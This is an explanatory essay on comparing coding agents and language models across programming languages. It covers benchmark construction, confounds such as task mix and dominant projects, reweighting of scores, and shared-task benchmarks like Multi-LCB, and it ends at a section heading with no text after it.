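# Comparing language models across programming languages on agentic coding tasks

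## Coding agents, their benchmarks, and three ways to compare across languages

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, over many steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, and uses the output of each command to choose the next one. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose results are checked automatically. Early benchmarks were almost entirely in Python. Newer ones cover other languages, including Go, Java, Rust and C#, and readers use them to judge which model to use for Go, how far C# lags behind Python, or which language an agent handles best. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for another.

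### One run of an agent

The model only produces text. Everything else goes through the harness (some papers say scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model can reply with a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model replies with a final message that contains no tool call.

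When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code, and runs the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The full record of such steps is called a trajectory, and trajectories differ between agents. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) parsed 143,209 of them in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. On the same 110 Python tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 13 actions per task, while Claude Opus 4.8, set to extra-high reasoning effort in Claude Code, took about 54. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed measurably on at least two of six measures of working style.

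Testing is one of the habits that differ. *Agent ATO* (2026) compares two attempts to fix the same page-navigation bug. The agent ran a test after most of its later edits in the first attempt, but made similar edits in the second without checking them.

### From a bug to a score

A small bug in gin, a Go web framework, illustrates how a benchmark scores such a run. For each web request, gin builds a Context object, whose `fullPath` field holds the route pattern that matched the request. Code that needs the Context after the request has ended uses a copy made by the function `Copy()`. That function sets the copy's fields one by one, and it used to leave out `fullPath`, so that field was an empty string in the copy. The pull request *fix(route): Add fullPath in context copy* on GitHub fixes the bug with one line: `cp.fullPath = c.fullPath`.

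To turn this into a task, a benchmark builder would follow the method of SWE-bench, the best-known collection of real bug fixes. Kabir, who extended that method to nine languages in SWE-bench Multilingual, describes the steps. The builder installs the project as it stood just before the fix in a container, an isolated copy of an operating system that already has the Go tools and the project's dependencies. The task text is the user's issue, here a complaint that a copied Context has lost its path. The tests that came with the real fix are called hidden tests because the agent can't see them. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the fix; for gin, such a test would set a path, copy the Context and check that the copy has the same path. Others are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass. Kabir ran the tests on each candidate task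 with and without the project's own fix, and discarded any task whose new tests already passed on the old code.

The agent reads the issue, searches for `Copy`, opens `context.go`, notices the missing field and adds the line. It runs `go build` to check that the project compiles and perhaps writes a quick test. The harness then collects the difference between the original and final files. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a tensor compiler, gives the agent two hours and grades its changes in a fresh container, so nothing the agent installed or left running can affect the result.

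A task counts as solved if every hidden test passes, and the pass rate is the share of tasks solved. Benchmarks differ in the details. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* requires three attempts per task and gives a zero to any attempt that crashes, times out or ends in a safety refusal. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) shows the agent all the tests, arguing that programmers also work with visible tests in their daily work.

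A one-line fix is small but not unusual. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the median fix is two lines for the gin tasks and ten lines for the whole set.

### What the language changes

A compiler translates a whole program into another form, usually machine code, before the program runs. An interpreter executes the program more or less directly. The distinction is not strict, since the standard Python interpreter also translates the source into intermediate code first. For an agent, the practical difference is whether there is a separate build step that can fail, as there is in Go and C# but ordinarily not in Python or Prolog.

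Languages also differ in when they check types. In a statically typed language such as Go or C#, the compiler checks that the operations on each variable make sense for its type. In a dynamically typed language such as Python or Prolog, that check happens only when the line runs, if at all.

Suppose the agent misspells the field in the gin fix and writes `c.fullpath`. The Go build fails and prints the file, the line and the name of the undefined field, and C# does much the same. The harness appends this message to the prompt, so the model can correct the slip in its next step without running a test. In Python, reading a misspelled attribute raises an error only when a test or script reaches that line, and assigning to a misspelled attribute creates a new one without any error. Mistakes can be even harder to spot in Prolog, where a program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means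 checking whether a statement follows from them. A misspelled constant inside a fact matches nothing, so the answer is `false`, the same as for a statement that really is false.

Compiler feedback can replace a test. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes an agent's tests for a new version setting in Flipt, a Go server. The tests never ran against the old code because the build stopped with the message "cfg.Version undefined".

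A compiler helps with errors in the form of code, but it can miss errors in what the code does. For the tasks where a compiler helped models most, *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) sorted the errors into groups such as missing code, faulty syntax and references to header files that did not exist. The gin bug compiled because an empty string is a valid string, and only a test could expose it.

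It is hard to say how much the early warnings help in practice. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports on one company that moved from Claude Opus to a model on its own hardware. The share of commits that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in work mainly in Python, and from 41.7% to 63.3% in work mainly in TypeScript, a statically typed extension of JavaScript. The study attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to the compiler. This is plausible, but the company probably used the two languages for different kinds of work, which could also explain the difference.

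### Why Python came first

Python projects are easy to set up. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one `pip install` command is often enough and that pytest covers most projects, while C and C++ projects use many build systems and test commands. The early benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP consisted of short Python exercises, on which recent models score 95% to 100%, according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). SWE-bench then took 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*), and most of its successors also used Python. Benchmark builders turned to other languages for two reasons. A Python score is weak evidence of how well a model works in other languages, and *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) responded with 1,632 tasks in seven of them.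 Kabir was also concerned that harnesses had come to rely on Python-specific tools, and so had in effect overfitted to the Python benchmark.

### Three questions

A pass rate depends on at least four things, which a formula makes explicit:

S(m, l, h, T) = the average, over all tasks t in the set T, of p(m, l, h, t)

Here p is the chance that model m, in harness h, solves task t in language l. Each of the three questions requires a different subtraction between values of p.

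Two models, m₁ and m₂, can be compared within one language l by computing S(m₁, l, h, T) − S(m₂, l, h, T). The harness h and the tasks T must be the same for both models.

One model's language gap is S(m, l₁, h, T₁) − S(m, l₂, h, T₂). The model and the harness stay fixed, and the two task sets must be equally hard. This last condition is the most difficult to meet because changing the language usually changes the tasks too.

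Subtracting one model's language gap from another's helps show whether the ranking of models changes with the language. A nonzero difference means there is an interaction, and a large enough one means the models swap places. Both models must be run on the same tasks within each language and with the same harness throughout.

The first question can have a sound answer when the second does not. For example, suppose a Go set has 75 easy tasks and 25 hard ones, a C# set has 25 easy and 75 hard, and each model does equally well in both languages on tasks of equal difficulty.

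| | Easy tasks, either language | Hard tasks, either language | Go set | C# set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| A minus B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Model A beats Model B by ten points in both Go and C#, and both results are correct. Each model scores twenty points lower in C# than in Go. That drop is entirely due to the task sets, though it could be mistaken for a weakness in C#.

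Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, writes the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of passing over the chance of failing) as the sum of an ability for the model, one for the harness and one for that particular pair, minus the difficulty of the task. Bulut applies this to SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, so the sum has no term for language. Suppose a language term is added and the tasks are native, meaning they come from existing projects in the language under test. Each task then exists in only one language, so raising the C# term and the difficulty of every C# task by the same amount leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged. More runs therefore would not help separate a hard language from a hard set of tasks. Separating them requires either assuming that the sets are equally hard or using shared tasks, which pose the same problem in every language.

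When two models attempt the same tasks, however, the language term and the difficulty both cancel. They also cancel for the third question, provided that each task is equally hard, relative to the others, for both models. If one model is better at bug fixes and the other at new features, their ranking will reverse between a Go set full of bug fixes and a C# set full of features, and the reversal will look like an effect of language.

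### Confounds, and the questions in real data

A confound is something other than the language that differs between the groups under comparison and could cause the gap. The main ones are these:

- Task mix, as in the invented scores: one language's set may hold more easy tasks, or more bug fixes, than another's.
- Hidden tests may be stricter in one language and reject correct solutions there.
- A harness may have search or editing tools that work only on Python code.
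- A slow build can use up a time limit that agents in other languages never reach.
- Some languages need more text for the same program, so an agent hits a token limit sooner.
- Models have seen far more public Python than Prolog, which is a low-resource language, one with little public code to train on.
- Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in the training data, may be worse for one language than for another.

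Whether the volume of training data is a confound depends on the purpose of the comparison. It is a confound when testing whether Prolog is inherently hard for language models, but not when a team is choosing a model for its Prolog code, because the effect of scarce training data is part of what the team needs to measure.

Published results show how poorly native tasks answer the second question. Kabir ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent and got 63% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which he took as a sign that models are better at Python. Within SWE-bench Multilingual, Rust came first at 58%, and C and C++ came last at 29%. Li and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a later model in the same family, in SWE-agent on other native tasks. C and C++ came first at 43.8%, Rust scored 28.9%, and Java, second in Kabir's results, came last at 16.1%. The model had changed too, but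 I would not expect a new version to nearly reverse the order of languages. The tasks are the likelier cause, and Kabir acknowledges that some languages may have had harder ones. Jiang and colleagues advise against strictly comparing pass rates between benchmark families, though they still find the relative rankings of models useful.

The first question is easier, but the harness and the tasks still have to match. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another on the same terminal tasks. Running every model in the same harness does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that a harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. Bulut counted 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 of which appear in only one harness, so for most entries the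 model's contribution to the score can't be separated from the harness's. Among the few models and harnesses tested in multiple combinations, the model accounts for about 81% of the variation in ability and the harness for 14%, with wide margins of error on both.

Li and colleagues also tested models on different sets of Java tasks. The Java scores of their four older models all fit a set of 62 tasks, but DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 39.2%, which no whole number of passes out of 62 can give, so it must have been tested on a different set. Comparing it with the older models in Java therefore does not meet the first question's conditions.

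Two of the older models are useful for testing the third question. Their scores are consistent with sets of 68 Go tasks and 62 Java tasks, except for Claude's 43.8% in Go under Claude Code, which doesn't match any whole number of passes out of 68.

| Harness | Go: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Go: DeepSeek-v3.1 | Java: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Java: DeepSeek-v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 39.7% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 27.4% |
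| OpenHands | 39.7% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 24.2% |
| Claude Code | 43.8% | 29.4% | 27.4% | 22.6% |

In SWE-agent, Claude leads by 19 points in Go and trails by 11 in Java, an interaction of about 30 points. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Claude leads in both languages, although its Go lead there may rest on a different set of tasks. So which model leads in Java depends on the harness, and Claude's Java deficit in SWE-agent is seven tasks out of 62, which could well be due to chance. By contrast, *SWE-Compass* (2025) found that differences between languages were consistent across models and agents, and that higher-ranked systems tended to improve across all languages together.

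## Tasks taken from real projects in each language, and the problem of task mix

Most of the scores by language quoted so far come from native tasks, which resemble the work people give to agents. But these tasks are poorly suited to measuring the gap between languages, because each step in building a task set filters tasks differently across languages.

### From a popular project to a checked task

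To choose projects, Kabir took nine popular languages from a Stack Overflow survey of developers and looked through the 100 GitHub projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) in each. He kept projects that used English and had many usable issues, then dropped about 30% because they would not build on his machine or took too long to build or test.

Other datasets use different thresholds. *SWE-Sharp-Bench* (Mhatre, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a set of C# tasks, required 5,000 stars. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) required 25 stars and 15 closed issues for widely used languages such as Python, Java and Go, but only 10 stars and one closed issue for rare ones. The lower threshold suits its purpose of supplying training tasks in 20 languages, but it also means that the rare-language tasks can come from much less popular and less active projects.

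The builder then looks for merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. A useful one refers to an issue and changes at least one test file. The changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the rest becomes the reference fix. This split is less clean in languages such as Rust, which allow tests inside ordinary source files, and Badertdinov and colleagues flag such cases. Kabir also read the issues and rejected those that were vague or where the developers had built something other than what the issue proposed.

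Each task needs a container in which the old code builds and its tests run, and this is harder to set up in some languages than others. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic pipeline on 137,048 pull requests. It produced a working container with readable test results for 41% of the requests in Python and Go, 27% in Java, 19% in Rust, and about 10% in C, C++ and C#. C# is difficult because one solution file can hold many separate projects, each compiled for several versions of Microsoft's .NET platform at once. The C# and C++ tasks that get through such a pipeline probably come from unusually tidy projects.

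Next, the builder looks for fail-to-pass tests. Wang et al. and Badertdinov et al. run the tests three times to remove any that pass or fail at random.

Requiring a fail-to-pass test can exclude feature requests in compiled languages. A test for a new feature usually calls a function that does not exist yet, so the old code plus the new test will not build, as happened with the Flipt server's version setting. Older pipelines treated the failed build as an error and discarded the task. Wang and colleagues count it as evidence that the feature was missing. In a sample of 488 of their tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, against about 9% in SWE-bench by their count. In Python, the missing function breaks only the test file that uses it, so applying the older rule to every language should remove more feature requests from Go or Java than from Python and can therefore give each language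 a different mix of tasks.

Finally, people check the remaining candidates. For *Multi-SWE-bench*, 68 annotators with at least two years' experience in the relevant language reviewed 2,456 candidates. Two annotators judged each task separately and then agreed on a verdict, and a team of 14 engineers audited the results. The annotators kept 82% of the Java candidates but only 57% of the TypeScript ones. Among the candidates scored for test coverage, 78% of those in Java got the top mark, compared with 9% in JavaScript. A wrong fix passes thin tests more easily, so a pass in JavaScript can be weaker evidence of a correct fix than a pass in Java.

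The resulting sets vary a great deal in size and in how much checking they received:

| Benchmark | Languages | Tasks | Projects | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9, without Python | 300 | 42 | Its builder, by hand |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 7, without Python | 1,632 | 39 | 68 annotators |
| SWE-PolyBench | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python | 2,110 | 21 | No human check that tasks are solvable |
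| SWE-Bench++ | 11 | 11,133 | 3,971 | Language models, with people checking a subset |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 20 | 32,079 | 3,617 | Three language models, which must all agree |
| SWE-Sharp-Bench | C# | 150 | 17 | Two of its authors |

The conference slides for *Multi-SWE-bench* list 2,132 tasks because they include the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, has the most lopsided language mix of the six, with 1,017 tasks in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java.

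### Scores by language, in 2025 and now

Kabir's gap of 43% against 63% in Python is out of date. By November 2026, LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% on that benchmark, the mean of five trials run by Anthropic. The model's Python score can be at most 3.4 points higher. Contamination may explain some of the rise, since the projects and their fixes are public.

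In March 2026, models still scored much lower on Multi-SWE-bench than on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on Multi-SWE-Bench* listed Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 44.3%, while Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on SWE-Bench Verified (Pass@1)* listed it at 77.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Seed1.8 each scored 31 to 34 points lower on Multi-SWE-bench. Harder tasks would lower all four models' scores by a similar amount, but so would a shortage of non-Python training code that affected all four developers, so the similar drops do not show which is the cause.

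Newer sets avoid old pull requests. DeepSWE, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, has 113 problems in five languages, with problems and tests written from scratch for real repositories. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. With an average of about 23 problems per language, a single problem changes a language's score by more than four points, so scores for individual languages would be imprecise. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) instead draws 2,590 tasks from a single pool of 58 projects in five languages. The tasks come in four sizes, from one function to a whole repository. Sharing a pool makes scores for small and large tasks easier to compare, but scores for different languages still come from different projects.

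The older results are still the most useful for seeing what a native score measures, because several teams published full breakdowns by language. The table shows three of them. In all three, the model ran in SWE-agent or an adaptation of it. The SWE-Bench++ scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes.

| Language | SWE-bench Multilingual (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Multi-SWE-bench (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | SWE-Bench++ (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
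|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 58% | 7% | 23% |
| Java | 53% | 23% | 40% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 35% | 7% | 35% |
| Go | 31% | 5% | 28% |
| C and C++ | 29% | 10% | 57% |

Across the three columns, Rust ranks first, fourth and last, while C and C++ rank last, second and first. The two columns for Claude 3.7 Sonnet use the same model and nearly the same harness, but their Rust scores differ by 51 points, while the widest gap between any two languages in Kabir's set is 29. Kabir also stopped runs at a cost of $2.50, whereas *Multi-SWE-bench* stopped them after 50 rounds. That difference would have to affect Rust far more than C to produce this pattern, so it seems more likely that the two sets contain very different Rust tasks.

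The SWE-Bench++ column calls for some caution. Claude's scores average about 41% when weighted by the number of tasks the paper lists for each language, but the paper reports 36.2% overall. All nine models' PHP scores are multiples of 1/14 (42.9% is 6/14), which suggests that they are based on about 14 tasks rather than the 100 listed.

### When one project stands for a language

The size of a native set is misleading, because a few projects often supply most of the tasks. In Multi-SWE-bench, 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from `cli`, GitHub's command-line tool, so the Go score is very nearly a score on that one program. The Svelte web framework supplies 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks, and Material UI, a library of interface components, supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem in Python, where Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks.

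Projects within one language differ at least as much as languages do. In Kabir's run, Claude solved all five tasks from the Rust project nushell but only two of seven from ruff, also in Rust. In Go, it solved three of five from Terraform and two of 14 from the web server Caddy. Leaving out Caddy would raise Go's solve rate from 31% to 39%, past JavaScript and TypeScript. By SWE-bench's count, 11 of the set's 12 C++ tasks come from the formatting library fmt. Chance can also have a large effect on results from so few tasks.

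With hundreds of Go projects, the quirks of any one would average out, and SWE-Bench++ and SWE-rebench V2 come much closer to that than the older sets. But adding projects doesn't remove differences in the kind of software people write in each language. Go has many servers and command-line tools, while JavaScript has many web interfaces. A team can reasonably use a broad sample of Go projects to estimate how an agent will do on typical Go work, but not to find out whether Go itself is harder for the agent, because the sample can't separate the effect of the language from that of the kind of program.

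Averages over several languages have a related weakness, because they depend on how many tasks come from each language. In SWE-PolyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Aider harness scored 24.1% in Python, 15.8% in Java, 13.0% in TypeScript and 12.6% in JavaScript. Its overall score is 14.1% because nearly half the tasks are in JavaScript, and it would be 16.4% if each language had equal weight. The problem is worse in a Stanford lab's table of *Multi-SWE-bench* results, which ranks 82 combinations of agent and model by average score although only a third of its cells have a result. In its sample tasks, the original harnesses appear only with Python problems, and their multilingual adaptations only with problems in other languages. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first with 57%, and this seems to be largely because it was run only on the Python tasks.

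### A gap with no language in it

Suppose an agent passes 70% of bug fixes and 30% of feature requests, in Python and Go alike. Suppose also that 80% of the tasks in the Python set are bug fixes, against 30% in the Go set. The scores are then:

- Python: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%
- Go: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42%

As with the easy and hard tasks in the earlier example, the whole 20-point gap comes from the mix.

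The repair is to compute both scores for the same mix. Write r(l, k) for the pass rate on tasks of type k in language l, and choose one set of weights w(k) that add up to 1. The reweighted score is

R(l) = the sum over all types k of w(k) × r(l, k)

With equal weights on bug fixes and feature requests, both languages score 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50%. With Python's own mix as the weights, both score 62%. The choice of mix changes the scores, but here the gap between the languages is zero under any shared mix because their pass rates are equal within each task type. Weighting individual tasks gives the same result. For the equal mix, each Go bug fix counts 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 times and each Go feature request 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 times.

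Suppose instead that the feature requests in Go are larger than those in Python, so the agent passes only 20% of the Go requests. Go's raw score falls to 35%, and its score at the equal mix is 45%, against 50% for Python. Reweighting removes most of the false gap, but the remaining five points still look like an effect of Go, even though they come from the size of the tasks.

### Reweighting real results

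*Multi-SWE-bench* allows the same calculation on real data, with difficulty in place of task type. Its annotators estimated how long a person would need for each task: up to 15 minutes (easy), up to an hour (medium) or longer (hard). The benchmark's paper gives a matching split for the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the adapted version of OpenHands:

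| Difficulty | Share of Python tasks | Python pass rate | Share of JavaScript tasks | JavaScript pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39% | 72% | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 52% | 45% | 29% | 8% |
| Hard | 9% | 11% | 68% | 3% |
| All | | 52% | | 5% |

The raw gap is 47 points. If JavaScript had Python's mix of difficulty, its score would be about 16% and the gap 36 points. If Python had JavaScript's mix, its score would be about 23% and the gap 18 points. So the mix of difficulty accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the raw gap, depending on which mix is the standard. Unlike in the invented example, the reweighted gap depends on the mix used, because Python's lead is much larger on easy tasks (42 points) than on hard ones (8 points). Neither mix is the only correct choice, so a published reweighted gap should come with the mix used to calculate it.

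Even after reweighting, the score does not measure how well a model handles JavaScript in general. Three quarters of the JavaScript tasks come from Svelte, and the 30% pass rate on easy tasks is based on three successes out of ten. The two languages had different annotators, and the "hard" group has no upper limit, with reference fixes averaging 92 lines in JavaScript and 56 in Python. The tests also differ in quality. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers the pass rate within its group, and reweighting does not correct for this.

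Reweighting also depends on sorting the tasks by a property that affects pass rates, and bug fix versus feature request may be a weak choice. In SWE-PolyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Aider passed 13.8% of bug fixes and 15.1% of feature requests, a difference well within the margin of error. In Agentless, another harness, it passed 8.8% and 5.2%. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports 17.97% for bug fixes in Java, 3.91% for new features and 1.56% for improvements to existing features. These figures add up to 23.44%, the agent's overall score in Java, so they must be shares of all Java tasks, not pass rates for each type. The bug-fix figure is largest at least partly because there are more bug fixes.

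Benchmark builders also report conflicting figures for task types. Rashid and colleagues classify 18.4% of SWE-bench tasks as feature requests, twice the share Wang and colleagues report. Mhatre and colleagues report 91 bug fixes among their C# tasks in the body of their paper but 97 in the appendix.

Size is a better predictor, and easier to measure. In SWE-PolyBench, the pass rate for Claude in Aider fell from 17.7% on tasks that change one file to 8.0% on tasks that change three. But larger fixes are not always harder. In Multi-SWE-bench, the easy Rust fixes average 319 lines and the medium ones 114, because some long fixes repeat one simple edit many times.

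When several such properties matter at once, a regression can adjust for all of them together. Mhatre and colleagues report headline success rates of 40% in C# and 70% in Python, but the C# tasks are far larger. The average reference fix changes 131 lines in 4.9 files in C#, compared with 14 lines in 1.2 files in Python. They fitted a logistic regression (a model of the log-odds of success) to the results of three language models in SWE-agent, with the size and spread of the fix, the language model and the programming language as predictors. After this adjustment, Python was still significantly easier than C#, and Java was about as hard as C#.

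This is better evidence than the raw gap and shows that fix size cannot be the whole explanation. But the regression does not control for project, test quality or issue clarity, and the Python tasks come from 12 famous projects. Most of the paper's Python and Java rates also come from public leaderboards, not the team's own runs. One of them, 14.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent on Java, is well below the 23.4% that *Multi-SWE-bench* reports for that model in its adapted SWE-agent.

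### Does less training data explain the gap?

The usual explanation for a weak score outside Python is that the model has seen less code in that language. Wang and colleagues use training data to explain the strength of Python and Java, *Multi-SWE-bench* uses it to explain the weakness of C and C++, and Rashid and colleagues suggest something similar. The explanation is plausible, and the native sets can test it. A model's training data is the same on every benchmark, so if the explanation is right, its strong and weak languages should be roughly the same on every benchmark too.

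The amount of training data in a language does not by itself explain a model's scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same training data, scored 58% on Kabir's Rust tasks and 7% on those in Multi-SWE-bench. JavaScript has an enormous amount of public code, yet it was the model's worst language in Multi-SWE-bench. In SWE-Bench++, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 55% in C# and 53% in Ruby but only 34% in Python. GPT-5 did score highest in Python there, at 44%, so the claim by Wang and colleagues that models generally do better in Python and Java fits GPT-5 but not Claude.

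These results don't rule out an effect of training data, since swings of 50 points caused by the choice of projects could easily hide a real effect of ten points. The Python advantage that Mhatre and colleagues found after adjusting for size may well come partly from training data. It could equally come from harnesses first built for Python, or from models having seen Django and its issues many times. A table of scores by language can't rule out these alternatives, so it isn't enough to attribute a native gap to training data.

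### The earlier dispute over human-written code

Researchers argued over the same problem before coding agents existed, when they asked which languages lead human programmers to write more bugs. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues published a study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug" and "fix" and counted each match as a bug fix. They then regressed the number of defects on language, adjusting for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers. Eleven languages had a statistically significant association with defects. They described the effect as modest, but many later writers cited the study as proof that some languages cause fewer bugs.

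Emery Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2019 and found errors at several stages. Some changes appeared more than once because one project was a copy of another. The original team had identified languages by file extension, and many of the files it counted as TypeScript were translations of user-interface text, which can have the same extension. Programmers who inspected a sample of the supposed bug fixes judged that about a third were not bug fixes. After corrections, the number of languages with a significant association fell from 11 to four, and the remaining effects were tiny. Berger and colleagues concluded that the data could not support a causal claim, and that even a flawless analysis would leave too many uncontrolled differences between projects for a meaningful comparison of bug rates.

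Agent benchmarks have an advantage over the 2014 study by Ray and colleagues because the same agent attempts every task, whereas the study had to compare different people who had chosen their own languages. Hidden tests are also a more reliable measure of success than a word in a commit message. But the projects still differ between languages, and language models now assign many of the labels that researchers use to adjust for those differences.

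## Giving every language the same task

A benchmark can set the same tasks in every language, instead of reweighting results to try to correct for differences in tasks. A gap between languages then can't come from one language having more hard tasks than another.

One source of error survives. A task can be easier to express in one language than in another. For a single model in a single harness, the log-odds of solving task t in language l are roughly

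b(l) − d(t) + f(t, l)

Here b is how well the model does in the language generally, d is the difficulty of the task, and f is how well that particular task suits that particular language. Subtracting one language's result from another's removes d but not f. The f terms tend to average out over many varied tasks, but not over one or two, however often the agent repeats them. This matters because short problems take few enough resources that a study can use hundreds, while studies that have agents write whole programs can usually run only one or two.

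### Translating function tests

The early shared task sets were translations of Python exercises. *MultiPL-E* (2022) translated two Python sets, HumanEval and MBPP. According to *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024), *MultiPL-E* covered 18 more languages, chosen by TIOBE popularity ranking and use on GitHub.

A small translator for each language can convert a HumanEval problem by rewriting the function's header and its tests. This works because the functions take and return plain data, such as numbers, strings and lists, and never other functions, so each test is a call with an expected answer. One MBPP test of the same form checks that `smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 6)` equals 3. Nobody has to translate a solution, because the model writes the body of the function.

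MBPP's prompts included the assertions later used to grade the answer, so *MultiPL-E* also removed them from the prompts and kept them as hidden tests.

MultiPL-E's weak point is its translators. A Go or Java header must state types that Python code can leave out, and Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-LCB* that a one-line Python assertion can become several lines of Java. A mistake in one translator lowers the score only in that language, which looks the same as a real difference in model ability. Current models solve nearly all of the original exercises, so MultiPL-E now matters mainly as the start of this approach.

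### Contest problems that read input and print output

Programming contest problems are one way to avoid the translators. A contest program usually reads text from standard input and prints its answer, so each test is an input and its expected output. The same tests work for a program in any language.

Ivanova and colleagues applied this to LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. AtCoder and Codeforces problems already had the right form. LeetCode's tests call a Python function, so the team wrote a converter that turns the function's arguments into text. For example, the grid `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes a line with the number of rows, 2, followed by the lines `1 2 3` and `4 5 6`. An earlier set, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, avoided the conversion by using only problems already in this form.

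In Multi-LCB, the prompt for each problem is the same in all 12 languages apart from the name of the language. Every program gets six seconds and 4 GB of memory per test. The team read about 500 of the problems and found none that depended on a feature of one language.

The evaluation covered 24 models with public weights, each run ten times on problems published between February and May 2025. On each attempt, a model wrote a single program without running it or seeing any errors, so the scores measure code generation rather than agent performance. The table shows four of the models in seven of the languages.

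| Language | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| C++ | 72.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| C# | 57.3% | 66.5% | 61.6% | 29.9% |
| Go | 69.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 11.5% |
| Ruby | 70.2% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 18.3% |
| Rust | 70.5% | 47.7% | 63.1% | 2.8% |
| Scala | 54.1% | 57.6% | 62.3% | 6.0% |

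Python has the highest average over all the models, about 48%, with C++ and Java at about 44%. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that Python consistently does better than the other languages, but the five models with the best overall averages all scored slightly higher in C++ than in Python. Python's lead comes from weaker models, especially a few like OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which solves 64% of the problems in Python and almost none in Rust.

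With the problems held fixed, GPT-OSS-120B scores between 69.9% and 72.3% in nine of the 12 languages. It does noticeably worse in C#, Scala and, to a lesser degree, PHP. By contrast, on the native sets, one model's Rust score differed by 51 points between two benchmarks.

The results are also good evidence that the ranking of models can change with the language. Qwen3-235B-Thinking leads GPT-OSS-120B by 9 points in C# and trails it by 23 in Rust, a shift of 32 points. Faulty Rust tests or a time limit too tight for Rust would hurt both models, so they are unlikely causes of the reversal. Related models also had similar weaknesses. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort, had their two lowest scores in C# and Scala in all four configurations.

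The gaps between languages are less certain than the reversals, because a fault in one language's set-up would lower every model's score in that language. The team checked the conversion by comparing its Python scores with those published for the original LiveCodeBench. The scores differed by about three points on average, and the team concluded that the conversion had not made the Python tasks harder. However, 16 of the 17 scores were lower than the published ones, so something in the new set-up probably lowers scores by a few points. The check also covers only Python, and the team acknowledges that the conversion may change the difficulty by different amounts in different languages. For example, reading a list of numbers from standard input takes one short line in Python but more code in Java or Rust.

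### Aider Polyglot: six languages but not the same exercises

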